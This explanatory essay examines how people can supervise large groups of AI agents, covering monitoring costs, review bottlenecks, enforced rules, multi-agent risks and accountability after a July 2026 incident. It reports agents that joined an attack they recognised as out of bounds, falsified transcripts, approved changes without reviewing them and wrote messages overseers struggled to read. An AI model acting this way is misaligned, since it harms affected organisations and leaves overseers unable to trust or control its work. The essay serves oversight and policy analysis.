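Models can read everything, as they mostly did for the July investigation. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. One of them half-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for careless AI output. The software that sorted the July messages was so bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that Wijk and colleagues merged the two categories. Greenblatt had no strong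 reason to think the models helping him would sabotage the work, but he doubts this will remain true of later models.

Even an honest and fairly accurate model produces many false alarms when it monitors this many messages. Suppose it reads all 2.7 million, catches 90 of the 100 that matter and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. People would receive about 2,790 alerts in 88 hours, or about one every two minutes, and only 3% would be real.

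The reading also costs money. The July investigation used $400,000 of model access, or about $300 per transcript, though some of that paid for experiments. At the same rate, checking 10,000 agents would cost $3 million.

Supervisors can identify influential agents with less work by counting who writes to whom. Nobody appointed a leader in the Minecraft trial, but 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to Ada, the first name in the directory. Ada received 616 messages, about a tenth of the total, and other agents began asking it for permission before they acted. A program could have spotted Ada's central role from message counts alone. It could probably have found the main coordinator in July too. Message counts don't show whether such an agent is doing anything wrong, but they help a supervisor choose whose messages to read.

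### Noticing a problem in time to stop it

Wijk and colleagues studied the July group weeks after it had stopped. Following such a group in real time is harder than analysing it afterwards. Xataka's *700 agentes de OpenAI participaron en el ataque a Hugging Face* reports Greenblatt's view that researchers still lack adequate tools for understanding and controlling groups like this.

OpenAI now gives staff 30 minutes to show that a severe alert was false. A group as busy as the Navier–Stokes one would send about 15,000 messages in that time. Pausing the agents automatically when the alert begins would prevent those messages, but if there were many false alarms, the agents would rarely get any work done.

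An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. According to Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), the engineers on call after the warning of 27 June could see that the unusual traffic came from the tests and the store where agents got their software. They let the tests continue. At that point they needed a rule for when to stop rather than more monitoring, because they already had the information.

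### Approvals without review

Hugging Face's chatbot is a better guide to ordinary work than the July attack, because its agents were doing what people had asked. In most software projects, a colleague reviews each change a programmer proposes before it is merged into the shared code. The agents merged about 8,500 changes in nine days, or one every 91 seconds. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would have taken ten people working around the clock.

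Patiño and colleagues tried different ways of organising the agents and limited the number of open requests. If agents propose changes faster than others can review them, the queue grows, and the code an old proposal was written for may have changed by the time anyone reads it. A limit keeps the queue under control by making agents clear some of the waiting work before they add more.

A limit doesn't make reviewing any faster, though. If a careful review takes five minutes, a merge every 91 seconds keeps more than three reviewers busy all the time. When reviewers fall behind, everyone else has to wait, and they can end the wait most quickly by approving changes without reading them.

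The experiment ran into bottlenecks, and agents approved one another's changes without really reviewing them. Suppose that 850 of 8,500 proposed changes contain a mistake. Reviewers who catch 80% of the mistakes let 170 through, while reviewers who approve everything let through all 850. If the agents correct the changes that reviewers send back, all 8,500 changes are approved and merged in both cases, so a supervisor who checks only for approvals can't tell which reviewers caught mistakes.

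The rate at which reviewers ask for corrections would be more informative. A supervisor could also submit some changes with known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. The careful reviewers in the example would catch about 40 of 50 such changes. Reviewers that run on the same model as the author may still miss the mistakes that model tends to make, however carefully they read.

### Rules that software enforces

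Patiño and colleagues found that rules held better when the server enforced them than when the agents received them as instructions. Instructions are probably weaker because they are only text in an agent's record. Everything else in the record, including requests from other agents, also influences the model's output, and an instruction may have less influence as the record grows. A rule on the server applies regardless of what the agent has read. If the server accepts only changes that pass the tests, it rejects a failing change even when the agent has a good argument for it.

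MegaAgent gave its agents some rules as instructions and enforced others in software. Its minister agents may well have broken the instruction to consult no more than five citizens, but no agent could skip the version check on shared files.

Software can enforce only what it can check. It can require an approval from a second agent, but it can't make that agent pay attention, so agents can follow the rule without reviewing anything. A server could reduce the problem by choosing each reviewer at random, which would make it harder for two agents to keep approving each other's work. It could also run the tests itself instead of relying on an agent's claim to have run them.

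Enforcement also has to cover every connection between the agents. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in its July tests from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the store wasn't specifically designed to keep users apart. The isolation was therefore partly an assumption, which its operators would have discovered only by testing it.

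### Whether safe agents make a safe group

Instructions, server rules and tests usually apply to one agent at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argue that this leaves out risks that exist only in groups. They divide the ways a group can fail into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination:** Agents share a goal but fail to work together. For example, two agents each make a change that passes its own tests, and the two changes break the program when combined.
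- **Conflict:** Agents have different goals and harm each other or the people around them, even though each does exactly what its owner wants.
- **Collusion:** Agents cooperate where people want them to compete, such as sellers that keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues add that errors that do little harm in one agent can build up as they spread through a network, and that a group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has. They object that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon work with each other.

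The July incident supports the point about abilities, since the investigators believe that the group reached milestones a single agent probably couldn't have reached. It gives weaker support to the claim that safe agents can form a dangerous group, because its agents weren't safe individually. Most of those that recognised the attack as out of bounds took part anyway, and the group wouldn't have formed if each agent had stopped and reported that its task was impossible.

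The Hugging Face experiment is better evidence for that claim. One agent that approves other agents' changes too quickly does little harm, and a developer who tested it alone might never notice. But when most of the agents do it, the project loses its main protection against mistakes. Another example comes from one of the follow-up studies to De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, in which groups settled on positions that their members rejected individually.

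Experts also differ on whether groups are a separate risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's answers and can revise their own. One participant, writing about the responsibility of AI infrastructure providers, suspects that people will lose track of "millions of autonomous AI agents". Another describes groups as "more a catalyst of other risks". A third suggests that proper controls on deployed systems can reduce the danger of coordinated cyberattacks. These are individual remarks, so they don't show how common each view is.

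The July incident fits the description of groups as a catalyst, because the group strengthened a tendency the agents already had. Making each agent more willing to stop would therefore also make the group safer. The hasty approvals need a different remedy, because that fault is hard to find until many agents work together.

Testing large groups is expensive, however, because one run with 10,000 agents costs much more than a thousand runs with a single agent. Smaller groups are affordable to test, but in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment some models agreed reliably in groups of 30 though not in larger ones. A test with 30 agents could give the wrong idea of what 1,000 would do.

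### Whether people can read what agents write

A common reply to these worries is that a group should be easier to inspect than a single model. Researchers can only partly interpret the numbers that represent information inside a model. Agents, however, have to share information with each other in writing, so a group of a hundred leaves a record of exchanges that would otherwise be hidden inside a single model.

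The July investigation partly supports this. Wijk and colleagues could trace how one agent passed a project to another, who vetoed what and how a convention spread, because the agents had written it all down. But the reply compares a group's messages with a single model's hidden computation, even though a single agent also writes out its reasoning and each member of a group also has hidden computation. People may not be able to tell from the messages why an agent decided to act. To find the motives in the July attack, the investigators had to read the agents' private reasoning.

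Copies of one model may also act alike without exchanging messages, as the two July agents apparently did when they separately invented mailboxes. An investigator can't find this kind of coordination by reading messages.

People can also have trouble understanding the messages that agents do send. In one message on the July board, an agent writes that its task is impossible and asks another to share details of its research. The request is a single string of capitals, code names and numbers joined by underscores. A reader can pick out "CAN_YOU_SHARE_DETAILS", but would need to know the agents' tasks to understand most of the rest.

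The investigators misread one of the most important names. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the group's large projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, usually the main coordinator's. They also marked passages in the agents' reasoning that they weren't sure they had understood. According to Mother Jones, David Rein, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation, wrote that the agents had developed "their own dialect".

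It isn't clear whether training caused the odd format of the messages. OpenAI had trained the main model in settings with several agents, and reinforcement learning rewards a message for its results even if no person can read it. In an extreme case of this, small neural networks in earlier experiments invented their own symbols. But the July agents were writing in a place that no one had built for conversation, which could explain part of the format. A developer could separate the two explanations by giving the same model an ordinary messaging tool and comparing its messages before and after multi-agent training. If training is the cause, the developer could reward messages that people can read, probably with some loss of speed.

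A written record must also be accurate to be useful. About 7% of the July transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small-scale falsifications by agents. A supervisor therefore needs separate software to keep a log that the agents can't write to.

### Who answers for a decision no single agent made

Suppose the finished chatbot shows one user's conversations to another. One agent changed how the chatbot stores conversations, a second changed the login, two more approved these changes, and the server merged them. Each change was harmless on its own, so no agent decided to expose anyone's data.

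An agent can't pay compensation or lose its job, so a person or an organisation has to be responsible for the harm it causes. If all the agents work for one company, that company chose the model, set the task and could have stopped the work. A user who is harmed shouldn't have to find out which agent made the mistake, but the company needs to know so that it can fix the cause.

How people describe a group can affect whom they blame. In an essay on the July incident, Rao contrasts two readings of the same records. In one, hundreds of agents founded a primitive machine civilisation. In the other, a company had an ordinary security failure, with badly isolated software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. The second reading draws attention to the people who ran the tests rather than to the agents.

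The causes known so far involve several groups of people. Qubit blames broken tasks, which it puts at 30–40% of the total, and training that taught the models never to give up. That share may be too high, since OpenAI's models had solved 78% of the tasks. The makers of ExploitGym didn't intend any task to be impossible, and it can be hard to tell in advance whether one is. OpenAI carries most of the responsibility because it chose the test, trained the models and ran the shared systems, though nobody there planned an attack.

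Responsibility is much harder to assign when the agents have different owners. If 500 customers' agents all react to the same rumour and sell, the price may collapse even though each agent followed reasonable instructions. Hammond and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes liability for harm that no single system caused, and they suggest learning from the regulation of financial markets. One option is to make the marketplace operator responsible for limits and emergency stops, because the operator can see all the trades and no single owner can.

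Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* also raises the possibility of agents persuading each other to pursue goals that none of their users would have wanted. Each user could then truthfully say that the goal came from someone else's agent.

To trace an action to a particular agent, people need records that they set up beforehand. On the July board, agents chose their own names, and one later impersonated another by accident. A server that issues each agent an identity and attaches it to every message would prevent most of this confusion. Even identifying the company behind the attack took time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

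METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Its May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They should also check whether different copies of a model colluded. The July investigation did not meet this standard because its access and scope were limited.

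### What frameworks and laws cover

Safety frameworks and laws were mostly written for single models. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards when a model's capabilities pass set thresholds. If several hundred agents can do something that one can't, testing one agent could place the model below a threshold that the group would cross. A developer can correct for this by testing groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues recommend such tests, along with new forms of documentation for systems that will interact.

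The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to companies that provide or deploy AI systems and to providers of general-purpose models. This approach suits a group of agents owned by one company, because a regulator can hold the company to its duties without identifying the agent at fault. The Act is harder to apply to a group with many owners, since each company may have met its duties for its own agent.

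In July 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill called the Frontier Act. It would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Suspending a model would be effective against a group like the one in July, in which nearly all the attacking agents were copies of one model. It would work less well against agents running on models from ten different companies, because the government would first have to decide which of the ten posed the risk.
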